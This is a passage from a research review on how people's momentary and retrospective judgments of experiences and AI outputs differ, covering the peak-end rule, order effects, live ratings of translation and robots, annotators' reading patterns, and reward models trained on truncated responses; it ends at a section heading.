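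Schreiber and Kahneman found the same pattern with unpleasant noises. According to *Back to Bentham?*, people preferred to rehear ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four at 66 rather than the ten loud seconds alone. They kept preferring the longer noise throughout a series of ten decisions.

### Peak-end against the plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores correlated with retrospective evaluations at 0.581 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which means they account for about a third of the variance in those evaluations. They were a better predictor than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability. Duration had essentially no effect.

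However, the average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak-end rule did. This seems to be a problem for a theory in which people ignore most of what happened to them.

Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, give two reasons why the peak-end rule and the average are so hard to separate. First, people differ in how strongly they react to the same thing. If one patient reports pain of 2, 3, 3, 2 and another reports 6, 7, 8, 7, the second comes out worse on the mean, the peak, the end and any sensible combination of them. Second, impressions persist. When each moment resembles the one before, the last moment reflects much of what came earlier, so a person who judged by the ending alone would still get the average roughly right.

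Differences between people can inflate a correlation, just as differences between prompts did in the example of two measures of agreement. The correlation of 0.67 from the Toronto hospital was computed across patients, so some of it must come from some patients giving high numbers throughout and others giving low ones. It doesn't measure how well peak-end would rank two colonoscopies for the same patient. The researchers computed the film correlations within each viewer, which avoids this problem, but the films ranged from mild to intense, and that could also inflate the correlations.

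An experimenter can separate the rules by changing only the order of events. The series 8, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 2, 8 have the same total, mean and peak, but their peak-end scores are 5 and 8. Alternatively, researchers can test whether peaks and endings predict people's judgments after accounting for the mean.

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical study of 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants rated their happiness four or five times a day at random moments, giving 131,575 sets of ratings. They then answered a retrospective question, and its wording affected the results. The weights below show how far the answer moves, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay fixed. "Peak" is the happiest single rating and "end" is the last one.

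| What the researchers asked | People | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they feel happy in general | 1,889 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Whether they felt happy over the past four weeks | 411 | 0.47 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| What their average response had been | 374 | 0.67 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

The mean is the strongest predictor in every row. For the general question, adding the peak and the end raised the explained variance only from 45.7 to 48.1 per cent. When the researchers asked people to estimate their average response, the single best and last moments no longer had a detectable effect. The best day and the best week still did, so asking for an average didn't remove every distortion. The smaller groups also make weak effects harder to detect.

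The last rating may matter partly because people answered the retrospective question soon after giving it. A cheerful person could rate their life in general more highly without recalling the past month at all. The "end" effect would then come from current mood, and it would fade if the researchers waited before asking the question.

Neubauer et al. (2020), in *How was your day?*, found something similar for single days. Evening ratings agreed fairly well with the average of the day's momentary ratings, with small biases towards the worst and most recent negative feelings. In everyday life, then, retrospective ratings seem to be noisy, slightly biased averages. The striking reversals come from experiments in which researchers designed the ending to produce them.

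Even deliberate attempts to produce a peak-end effect sometimes fail. An earlier study had found that children who received a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people that were designed to reproduce this kind of result. In the first, people who got only a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, those who got a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it at 5.76, and those who got only a lollipop rated it at 4.53. A statistical comparison favoured the absence of a peak-end effect by 12 to 1.

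These ratings also count against averaging, which would have put the pair somewhere between the Mars bar and the lollipop. People seem to have judged the pair by the better of the two sweets. Rating sweets is very different from rating a colonoscopy, since nobody ate the sweets first and the experience had hardly any duration. But an annotator who quickly scores a two-part answer is arguably in a similar position to the people rating the sweets.

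### Why the last moment might count for more

An end effect could arise because the final moment is the most recent one or because it often reveals how things turned out, so endings may have no special weight of their own. These explanations have different implications for text.

The evidence on memory is fairly good. Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025), in *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, studied a judgment that has little to do with pleasure or pain. Participants went through short sequences of food products with environmental impact labels, then rated how environmentally friendly the whole sequence was, from 1 to 9. Most labels were yellow, for intermediate impact. One item or pair of items had a green or red label, and the researchers varied where it appeared.

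Moving the unusual label changed the ratings, although it shouldn't have, because the environmental impact of the shopping stayed the same. Participants rated sequences that ended with a green label higher than sequences that began with one, and red labels had the opposite effect. In a second experiment with 60 people, participants sometimes had to add up a few numbers before giving their rating. This short delay reduced or removed the extra influence of the last item, as expected if people had been relying on a fresh memory of it. The delay also pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were forgetting the green and red labels wherever they had appeared.

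Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, found something similar with lists of words. People's judgments of a list's pleasantness depended on where a negative word appeared and how easily they could recall that word. If memory is the cause, the end effect should weaken when people can look back at the beginning.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when an episode ends in disappointment, people may discount the hope they felt along the way and judge only by the end. They also expect that the beginning sometimes dominates the judgment, and they cite evidence that how fast an experience improves or deteriorates matters too. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, add that the most important feature of an experience may be whatever gave it meaning, such as a marriage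 proposal during a trip or the discovery of a polyp during a colonoscopy.

A reader may grow hopeful while reading a promising proof, then find that the last line contradicts the theorem. That reader will probably discount those hopes as well. It would be odd to call this a memory bias, because the last line shows what the earlier lines were worth, and rereading the proof won't restore the reader's enthusiasm.

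### When people do count duration

After Ariely and Loewenstein published a critique of duration neglect and Kahneman drafted a reply, the three wrote the *Joint Comment* together to set out what they agreed and disagreed about.

They agree that people take duration into account when something draws attention to it. Someone choosing between a five-day cruise in first class and a two-week cruise in tourist class will weigh length against comfort. Duration may even be the main thing people remember about labour pain or a commute. They also agree that ignoring duration is often the right way to answer the question being asked. If a friend asks how painful your colonoscopy was, you can sensibly describe the worst moment and leave out how long it took.

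That creates a problem for studies that ask people to rate "total pain". Ariely and Loewenstein argue that some people understood the question as asking about a typical moment, and so weren't neglecting anything. Kahneman replies that the film viewers also neglected duration in a less ambiguous task, in which 96 people ranked clips for a future videotape, with instructions to minimise the overall unpleasantness for its audience. Ariely and Loewenstein answer that the viewers may have expected the researchers to decide the length of each clip. Kahneman calls this a strained reading, since the instructions said that the tape would contain the clips the viewers had just seen.

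Ariely and Loewenstein also question the hospital study, in which only 17 per cent of the patients had received no drugs, because sedatives can distort a person's sense of time. Kahneman responds that patients who had to report their pain every minute could hardly have lost track of time altogether, and that the doctors, who were not sedated, also neglected duration.

Kahneman and his critics Ariely and Loewenstein disagree most deeply about which experiments resemble ordinary life. When each participant experiences many episodes of different lengths, duration reliably affects the ratings. Kahneman thinks such designs make people notice the variable under study, whereas people usually evaluate events one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein think daily life is full of repeated trade-offs involving time, such as which route to take home.

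For human feedback on AI, the developer settles this argument through the design of the interface. A user who clicks a thumbs-up after one conversation evaluates a single event, whereas an annotator who compares hundreds of pairs is much closer to a participant in a repeated design. The annotator can also see the lengths of the two responses on the screen.

Seeing the options side by side seems to make a large difference to people's judgments. In unpublished experiments that *Back to Bentham?* mentions, people who saw a short and a long discomfort profile together almost always preferred the one with less pain. Most people who judged the same kind of profile one at a time followed the peak-end rule and implicitly favoured the longer one. The cold-water students chose between two memories, without a side-by-side comparison, and picked the one they disliked less.

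### From an experience to a page of text

*Back to Bentham?* cautions that its experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasure with displeasure. A chatbot user often steers the conversation, and may enjoy one paragraph and be annoyed by the next. The exact formula could easily change under those conditions.

A person can also reread a text, whereas a patient can't go back over a colonoscopy. If endings dominate because they are fresh in memory, an annotator who scrolls back to the opening should show a smaller end effect. This is a prediction from the memory experiments, not a finding about chatbot responses. An annotator who has already judged dozens of long answers that day may well rely on memory instead of rereading.

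Judging correctness also differs from judging discomfort, because one false premise can invalidate everything built on it, whereas discomfort at one moment doesn't change how much the previous moment hurt. If a program deletes the wrong file in its second line, twenty tidy lines afterwards don't make up for it. A rater who gives extra weight to the last sentence of a response may be judging well if that sentence contains the answer. Still, the experiments with environmental labels suggest that order can affect factual judgments too. People were swayed by the last label even though the labels contained all the information needed for a correct rating.

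Temporal monotonicity has no clear counterpart in text. Extra pain always makes an episode worse, so preferring the longer cold-water trial looks like a mistake. An extra paragraph can improve a response by answering a question the user forgot to ask, or make it worse by repeating what the user already knows. A rater can therefore prefer either the shorter or the longer of two accurate answers without violating any principle. To show that raters neglect length, a researcher would first have to establish how much the added text improved or worsened the response.

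The effect of peaks may carry over to judgments of model outputs better than the effect of endings. A single offensive remark or invented citation can plausibly dominate people's judgment of a long response, wherever it appears. If it appears late, people judging only the earlier text can't take it into account. The meta-analysis doesn't show how often such a peak dominates the judgment, because it doesn't separate peaks that reveal a serious fault from peaks that are only vivid.

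A rating task most resembles the original experiments when a person goes through something once, in order, and then judges it on its own from memory. Examples include rating a long spoken conversation with an assistant or a robot's attempt at a task. The task least resembles them when an annotator has two short answers open side by side and a list of facts to check. If the two responses are long, the annotator may still be comparing memories of them, even with both open.

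Researchers could easily test whether these findings carry over to model outputs by using responses whose parts are independent of each other, such as five tips for sleeping better. They would put the weakest tip first in one version and last in another, and show each rater only one version. Since the content is identical, any difference between the average ratings would be an effect of order. If memory is responsible, the difference should shrink when raters can scroll back, and shrink further when they see both versions together. Ratings collected after the third tip would differ between the versions because the raters would have read different tips by then.

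## Ratings given while the output unfolds

People give live ratings by pressing buttons, moving a slider or, with a robot, taking over the controls. Unlike a single score at the end, these ratings show when something went wrong.

Live ratings also have drawbacks. The rater has to watch and score at the same time, and always reacts a little late. Rating live may also change how the person judges the whole afterwards, which is a problem for any experiment that collects both kinds of judgment from the same people.

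### Answering after every part or only at the end

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, the best-known account of how opinions change as evidence arrives. In this model, a person starts with an opinion, called the anchor, and each new item of evidence moves it part of the way towards what that item suggests.

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), a paper on how people learn about causes, describes a finding about people who saw a sequence of numbers and estimated the mean. Those who gave a new estimate after every number behaved as if they had stored a single value and moved it part of the way towards each new number. Those who answered only at the end behaved more as if they had remembered some of the numbers and averaged them.

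The step-by-step process has a simple formula, where $x_k$ is the new item, $S_k$ is the opinion after it, and $w$ is the portion of the way that the person moves:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w\,(x_k - S_{k-1})$$

Suppose a chatbot response has two good paragraphs worth 8 each and a poor one worth 2. One reader starts with the first paragraph's value as the score, then moves the score halfway toward the value of each new paragraph. Another reader finishes the response and then averages the three values.

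| Paragraphs, in order | Step-by-step scores | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 2 | 8, 8, **5** | 6 |
| 2, 8, 8 | 2, 5, **6.5** | 6 |

The step-by-step reader prefers the version with the poor paragraph first, although the content is the same. The last paragraph always makes up half of this reader's score, however many came before it. The order effect would disappear if the adjustments shrank with each paragraph. If the reader moved half of the way at the second paragraph and a third at the third, the score would be exactly 6 for both versions.

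When the evidence bears on whether a claim is true, the model adds a contrast effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same disconfirming evidence should lower a strong belief more than a weak one. In a simple version, confirming evidence of strength $a$ removes a fraction $a$ of the person's remaining doubt, and disconfirming evidence of strength $b$ removes a fraction $b$ of their belief.

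Suppose a reader is 50 per cent confident in a proof, then reads one encouraging step and one worrying step, each of strength 0.4. If the encouraging step comes first, confidence rises to 70 per cent and then falls to 42. If the worrying step comes first, confidence falls to 30 per cent and then rises to 58. A reader who waits until after both steps and lets them cancel out stays at 50. The gap between the two orders is always $a \times b$, the product of the two steps' strengths, which here is 16 percentage points. If both steps are encouraging, confidence ends at 82 per cent in either order.

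The model predicts that order matters when the evidence is mixed, and matters more when the conflict is sharper. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which, as predicted, the latest item had extra influence when items conflicted, and the effect was larger when they were further apart in value. Training people to understand the task didn't remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who collect evidence piece by piece, and notes that the model also predicts order shouldn't matter if all the evidence points the same way.

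Rating a response in steps should therefore be fairly safe if the response is uniformly good or bad. It is riskier if the response starts well and ends badly, or the reverse, and these are also the cases where momentary and retrospective judgments seem most likely to differ.

The model doesn't always give the latest evidence more weight. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that early evidence counts more in some sequences. People asked for a single answer at the end may also form one earlier. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of a gambling game with inflating balloons, raises the possibility that players switched between forming a judgment as they went and waiting until the end.

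### When rating changes the verdict

In *Combining Experiences over Time* (1998), Dan Ariely applied painful heat or pressure in patterns that varied in intensity and length, and had some participants report their pain continuously. Participants' later ratings depended heavily on how intense the pain was at the end and whether it had been getting better or worse. Continuous reporting weakened the influence of that pattern.

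Ariely and Gal Zauberman's *On the Making of an Experience* (2000) suggests a reason. The trend of an unpleasant experience strongly affected people's overall evaluation when the experience was continuous, but mattered less when it was divided into parts. Frequent ratings may have a similar effect by dividing an experience into parts that people then weigh more equally.

This seems to conflict with the belief-adjustment model, in which answering step by step gives the last item more weight. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Hogarth and Einhorn's participants kept revising an opinion about the whole sequence. Ariely's participants reported how much pain they felt at that moment, which doesn't require an opinion about the whole. If that's right, asking "How good is this response so far?" could strengthen the effect of the ending, while asking "How good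 is this paragraph?" could weaken it. Nobody seems to have tested this on chatbot responses.

The problem also occurs outside laboratory studies of pain. *The cost of asking* describes four experiments, with 868 participants in total, that used an opinion survey about organisations. All four produced clear evidence that the act of evaluating biased the judgment that followed.

The effect doesn't always appear, though. Students in the cold-water experiment chose the longer trial about equally often with and without live ratings, although the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

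*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* acknowledges that it had to assume each answer reflected the person's latest belief, and that repeated questioning didn't fundamentally change how people learned. Any study that compares live ratings with a later verdict from the same person needs similar assumptions. For example, if giving live ratings makes people weigh the parts more equally, their final verdicts will move closer to the average of those ratings. The study would then overstate how well that average predicts the opinion of an ordinary user, who rates nothing along the way.

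### Live ratings of translated speech

Live ratings suit simultaneous translation because the audience has to rely on partial output. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022) recruited 32 Czech speakers to follow German videos and recordings with machine-translated subtitles. The judges pressed a button to rate their satisfaction at that moment, from 0 ("I do not understand at all") to 3 ("Good"). They could do this whenever they liked, ideally every five to ten seconds.

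After each recording, the judges answered factual questions about it, roughly one for every 30 seconds of speech, and then rated the translation overall. The researchers matched each question to the stretch of speech that contained the answer and found which button each judge had pressed most often during that stretch.

Among judges who knew no German, the live ratings had no detectable relationship with whether they answered correctly (p = 0.24), but there was a clear relationship among beginners and more advanced speakers (p < 0.001 in both groups). When judges with very good German understood a passage, they mostly pressed 2 or 3 and almost never 0.

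Javorský and colleagues conclude that the judges without German were rating how readable the subtitles were and how much they flickered as the system rewrote them. Those judges could not notice a fluent mistranslation. The researchers recommend live rating only for judges with at least upper-intermediate knowledge of the source language. The same caution applies to anyone rating a half-finished legal argument or computer program without the expertise to check it.

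Timing might explain part of the difference between the groups. The researchers matched ratings to the moment when the speaker gave the answer, but the subtitles came later. After the system had translated a word, its final form appeared within three seconds in 90 per cent of cases and took longer in the rest. Judges who understood German could react to the speech itself, but those who relied on subtitles had to wait, so some of their reactions may have fallen outside the period the researchers examined.

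Factual questions measure what a person understood and remembered, while the overall ratings are closer to a retrospective judgment of quality. Javorský and colleagues used the overall ratings and the average of the live ratings to compare ways of displaying the subtitles. Five of these comparisons included at least six viewings of each layout.

| Layouts compared | Final rating (1 to 5) | Average live rating (0 to 3) | Same winner? |
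|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the video / below it | 2.50 / 2.20 | 1.33 / 1.64 | No |
| Below the video / over it | 2.00 / 2.59 | 1.47 / 1.42 | No |
| Two lines / five lines | 1.92 / 2.69 | 1.21 / 1.42 | Yes |
| Without / with highlighting of unstable text | 2.93 / 3.31 | 1.32 / 1.42 | Yes |
| Eighteen lines / five lines, audio only | 2.91 / 2.75 | 1.50 / 1.66 | No |

The live and final ratings favoured the same layout in only two of the five comparisons. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of rating disagree, because none of the differences between layouts was statistically significant and the apparent preferences may be little more than noise. Judges also gave their final ratings straight after the factual questions, when a judge who had just failed several of them would have known how much they had missed. That could lower a final rating without any change in how the judge remembered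 the subtitles.

Organisers of translation competitions have adopted continuous rating. According to *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024), native German speakers fluent in English listened to English talks and continuously rated a German translation as it appeared word by word. *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Macháček, Bojar and Dabre) found that live ratings of submissions to the 2022 competition correlated well with standard automatic metrics designed for ordinary, offline translation.

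The correlation with the metrics is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank translation systems. But the metrics are computer programs, so the correlation doesn't show that people would give the finished translation the same rating. As with prompts of different quality, the correlation across systems can also be good despite disagreement about which of two similar translations is better.

### Similar play, different scores

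A live rating is hard to use as reward if the same behaviour gets a high score in the first minute and a low one in the eighth. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this problem in an existing dataset in which 50 people each watched agents learn three video games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They gave continuous feedback from −1 to 1 for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each of the others. Each record paired a score with three consecutive game images and the agent's actions.

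Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to place similar-looking records close together on a map, then coloured each record by its score. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, neighbouring records often had very different scores. The pattern was weaker in bowling. To check that the map wasn't misleading, they searched one person's records for close matches at least 100 time steps apart. Some matches looked nearly identical but had received very different scores.

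They attribute this to changes in people's standards. Early in training, a person may reward an agent just for exploring, but later expect it to head for the treasure and mark it down for wandering. Similarly, in the virtual-dog experiment, people's ratings of the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before.

Other explanations are possible. Three images can't show that the agent is searching the same corner for the fourth time, but the person watching would know. If the scores are forecasts, the same situation can also deserve a different score later, because the agent has been learning and may play the rest of the game differently. Some of the variation is probably due to inattention. Ji and Chen give examples but don't measure how much each cause contributes, so their evidence establishes that live scores vary, but not that all of the variation is error.

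To fix this, they compare scores only with others given at almost the same time. They take ten consecutive records, covering about five seconds, and turn them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the record with the higher score is preferred, but if the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, the pair counts as a tie. They then train a reward model on these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula.

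Suppose a person gives exploring 0.7 and standing still 0.2 at the start. Eight minutes later, the person has become stricter and gives them 0.1 and −0.4. On the raw scores, late exploring looks worse than early standing still. In local comparisons, exploring scores 0.5 higher both times, so the change in strictness cancels out.

The method can't cancel out a real change of mind. If a person first prefers exploring to heading straight for a known treasure and later prefers the reverse, the labels from the two windows contradict each other. The method also discards any direct comparison between the beginning and end of a game, which a retrospective judgment would include.

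The agents kept training on the learned reward after the people had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, local comparisons in all three games beat a model trained to predict the raw scores. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then took a vote among the 50 people's reward models on each pair and trained a new model on the results. This gave the best performance overall and beat rewards designed by experts in the two more complex games.

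The agents performed worse without the short windows, which suggests that people's scores are more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session. The results show that local comparisons make live feedback more useful for training. They don't show whether these comparisons bring live feedback any closer to retrospective judgment, because nobody in the study judged a finished game.

### The moment a person steps in

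A person who takes control from a robot judges its behaviour at that moment, without being asked for a rating. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 such corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. They could stop the arm at any time to show it a better path.

The study tried to infer how people's opinion of the robot changed in the run-up to a correction. It did so by training a value function, a model that gives each moment of a run a score, under two different assumptions:

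- **Steady fall:** each moment is worse than the one before it, until the person intervenes.
- **Peak and drop:** the value rises to a peak, then falls until the person intervenes.

Nobody observed where the peak was, so the second version had to estimate its position while learning the values. A separate model then used up to ten seconds of these values to predict the time until the person stepped in.

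The steady fall predicted this better, with a mean error of 0.938 seconds against 1.109 for the peak and drop when each version compared only neighbouring moments. These figures come from the runs that Wang used to choose the models' settings, but the steady fall also had the lowest error in the final comparison of six models. The peak and drop's error was only slightly lower than the 1.119 seconds of a value function trained only on people's corrections of the robot, with no information about the run-up.

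The order of the values mattered as well as their size, since shuffling them in time made both versions' predictions worse. The models worked about as well on people whose corrections they hadn't seen in training.

Wang cites the peak-end rule as the motivation for the peak-and-drop assumption, but the rule is about how people remember an experience. It doesn't predict that the experience will improve before it gets worse, so this result isn't evidence against it. A run that deteriorates from start to finish still has a most intense moment and a last one, and people might well remember it by those two.

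The study has no retrospective judgments to test the rule against, because nobody asked people afterwards how the whole run had gone. Each person acted on what they had seen so far, and the correction replaced the rest of the robot's planned path, so they never saw how the original run would have ended.

The choice of runs narrows the evidence further. Wang used only runs in which a person stepped in during the first 90 per cent of the planned path. This excludes runs in which someone grew worried, held back and then saw the robot recover, and in those runs a poor momentary judgment could turn into a good retrospective one.

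We also can't tell from a correction which kind of momentary judgment prompted it. A person might stop the arm because it has been moving badly (a running total), because it is about to knock something over (a forecast) or because watching it is unnerving (instant utility). Wang notes that people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing at its task.

### Replays, delays and separate groups

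Replaying a video gives the rater another chance to notice what they missed or forgot. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) showed people two short videos of an agent's behaviour side by side, looping endlessly with no time limit. They hoped this would partly reduce the peak-end effect, but they didn't run a version without looping, so we don't know whether it did.

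In the translation experiment, judges who could consult the full translation while answering got 59 per cent of the factual questions right, compared with 36 per cent for judges who saw each subtitle once, without flicker. A rater who sees an output only once may therefore be judging it on much less information than it contained.

Replay helps people make better-informed retrospective judgments, but it can't recover their momentary ones. After the first loop, the rater knows how the video ends and may mark down a robot's first movement because they know it leads to a collision. Replay also becomes impractical for long outputs, since few people would watch an agent's four-hour coding session twice.

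Watching the video a second time also doesn't stop people from judging things that aren't in it. Bewley and Lecue warn that raters may respond to what they expect the agent to do next, or to an accident it narrowly avoided. A second viewing could make the near miss more noticeable.

Delay correction accounts for the rater's reaction time. Suppose an agent finds the treasure three seconds into a clip and the rater's score jumps a second later. If the system records a score every half-second, two records will pair good behaviour with a low score. Shifting all the scores back by one second fixes this.

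The right shift is hard to choose because people react quickly to a crash and slowly to a subtle error in an argument, so no single delay fits both. People also sometimes react before the event. If someone lowers their score because they see a collision coming, shifting the score back in time moves it even further from the collision. Delay correction also doesn't correct for standards that change over several minutes.

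Researchers can keep live ratings from influencing final ones by collecting them from separate groups. One group rates the output as it unfolds, and another watches without interruption and rates it at the end. Comparing the second group's final ratings with those of a third group that does both would show how much rating live changes the final rating. Conversation studies in which the same annotator scores every turn and then the whole conversation can't isolate this influence.

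Using a separate group for each rating requires many more people, because people have different standards. Suppose researchers are looking for a difference of half a point on a ten-point scale, where ratings have a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 250 people in each group. If the same people gave both ratings, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, about 75 people would be enough.

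Separate groups also can't show how often an individual changes their mind. If half the raters moved up two points and the other half moved down two, the group averages would be identical. To measure those changes, researchers have to ask the same person twice and accept that the first answer may affect the second. They could at least use the third group's results to estimate how large that effect is likely to be.

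## How early in a response the verdict forms

An annotator who picks the better of two finished responses may have stopped reading one of them halfway through. Developers record the choice as a retrospective judgment of both responses, but in that case it is partly a judgment of a prefix. Comparing it with an earlier judgment of that prefix would reveal little about the effect of the ending.

### What annotators read before choosing

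*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a response people read. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses and recorded the cursor as participants moved the mouse over the text to reveal it. The 300 participants, all native English speakers, each judged which response was more helpful in ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. They could reread whatever they liked.

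The PreferRead dataset uses conversations from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless collection. Responses averaged about 136 words after the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items.

People rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, but skipped more towards the end. On average they skipped 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose (p < 0.001), or about 16 and 11.5 per cent of a response of average length. De Langis and colleagues conclude that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and form a judgment in the middle of the text.

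In 54 per cent of trials, people also returned to the prompt or a response after moving on to another section. They reread the response they went on to choose in 38.4 per cent of trials, the one they rejected in 25.4 per cent and the prompt in 26.1 per cent. Of those who reread anything, 74 per cent returned to their chosen response last. This looks like a final check before clicking, but the data would look much the same if people tended to favour whichever response they saw last.

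The three annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed (p = 0.001), while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). Annotators who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Going back once may therefore be a sign of care, while switching repeatedly may be a sign of indecision. But annotators chose whether to reread, so we can't tell whether rereading improved their judgment.

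Annotators who read less of the text didn't disagree more often. Those who agreed had covered 58 per cent of the words, and those who disagreed 57 per cent. This is mildly reassuring about skipping, but easy pairs could mask any harm it does on harder ones, because people can stop early and still agree when one response is obviously bad.

### What a mouse trail can establish

The researchers counted a word as covered if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. People covered only 55 per cent of the words in the responses, but they may have read some of the other 45 per cent, because readers pass quickly over words like "the" and may be able to read a word while the cursor is on its neighbour. The skipping counts must use a stricter definition, since 45 per cent of 136 words would be about 61.

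Readers may not have understood every word they covered, because their attention can wander while the cursor rests on a sentence. The researchers discarded pauses of more than four seconds for this reason, but shorter lapses of attention would still count as reading.

The interface may also have changed how people read. In a pilot study, seven participants complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down. If revealing the end of a response takes effort, people will probably skip it more often than they would on an ordinary screen. The figures of 21.71 and 15.63 words therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates for ordinary annotation work.

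Readers may also skip the end of a response before reaching a verdict, since chatbots often close with a predictable offer of more help. The difference in skipping between rejected and chosen responses is better evidence of early judgment, because predictable endings should affect both. But that difference could also arise if people come to prefer the response they happened to read more thoroughly.

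Nobody asked the participants which response they preferred before their final choice, so the study shows where they stopped reading, but we can only infer when they decided. It also doesn't show that they compared two openings, since someone who read all of response A and only the first paragraph of response B compared a finished response with a partial one.

### Reward models trained on openings

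If verdicts form early, the opening of a response should contain most of the information needed to predict them. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They took datasets of response pairs in which one response was already labelled as better, cut both responses to the same fraction of their length, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs with the original labels.

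The researchers tested these models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows the overall percentage scores by how much of each response the training data included.

| Training dataset | All | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
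| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| SHP (written and labelled by people) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Cutting the second half of every response did little harm, and it helped RLHFlow considerably. Cutting three quarters hurt performance in every case. The half-point advantage of the Skywork model trained on 40 per cent is too small to mean much, because Qi and colleagues give only one score for each condition and don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

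The overall scores also don't show large changes in opposite directions across categories. When the researchers cut responses to 40 per cent of their length, Skywork's score on reasoning questions rose from 70.4 to 81.0, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4. Cutting responses in half raised RLHFlow's reasoning score from 59.8 to 83.7 and slightly lowered its scores on ordinary chat and safety.

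This is odd, since you'd expect the ending to matter most for reasoning. The models trained on full responses may have learned a misleading cue from the later text, such as length, or the category scores may be very noisy. Either way, the stable totals are weak evidence that endings contain nothing useful.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared the chatbots' answers with those of a standard baseline, adjusting for length. Before DPO training, the chatbot won 21.5 per cent of the time. Training on the first halves of responses raised this about as much as training on full responses (to 25.2 and 24.9 per cent, respectively), but training on the first quarters did not raise it (21.1 per cent).

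Despite these results, Qi and colleagues don't recommend ignoring endings, and they warn that training on truncated data could improve a model's benchmark scores while moving it further from what people value.

### Why openings can predict verdicts that people wouldn't give

Each truncated pair in this experiment kept the label that a person or a model had given to the full responses. Nobody judged the openings on their own, so the results don't show whether people who read only the openings would usually reach the verdict they would give after reading the full responses.

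Suppose responses with a direct answer in the first sentence beat those without one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on openings can learn to favour directness, and it will then predict the final verdict correctly for 70 per cent of such pairs. A person who reads the two openings in one of these pairs might prefer the warmer one, then change their mind when the full response never gets to the point. The opening would predict the final verdict well even though this person's early verdict was wrong.

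Some of the labels also come from AI models rather than people, as in UltraFeedback. The SHP results partly address this concern, because people both wrote and judged the responses in that dataset, and truncation barely changed the results. But if human annotators skip endings, as the PreferRead participants often did, their labels will contain little information about endings, and a reward model will lose little by never seeing them. The shallow signal would then reflect how people read, and careful readers might produce labels that depend more on the ending.

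How early the verdict forms also depends on the benchmark. Qi and colleagues illustrate their idea with a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, to which one response opens with the right answer and the other with the wrong one. A reader can choose between them from the openings alone. If both responses had worked through the comparison before answering, the openings might have been equally good. A benchmark with many pairs that open with their answers will make endings look unimportant.

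RewardBench scores also don't quite measure early judgment, because the models were trained on openings but then scored the benchmark's full responses. The results show that a model can learn from openings what good responses look like. This is a weaker claim than saying a reader can choose the better response from the openings alone.

In another, more relevant experiment, Qi and colleagues gave a scoring method based on an existing DPO-trained model only the beginnings of responses and checked how often it favoured the response labelled better. Openings alone predicted the labels fairly well, and accuracy improved as the method saw more text. This suggests how much an opening reveals, but a model rather than a person made the early judgments.

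### Can a reward model score half a response?

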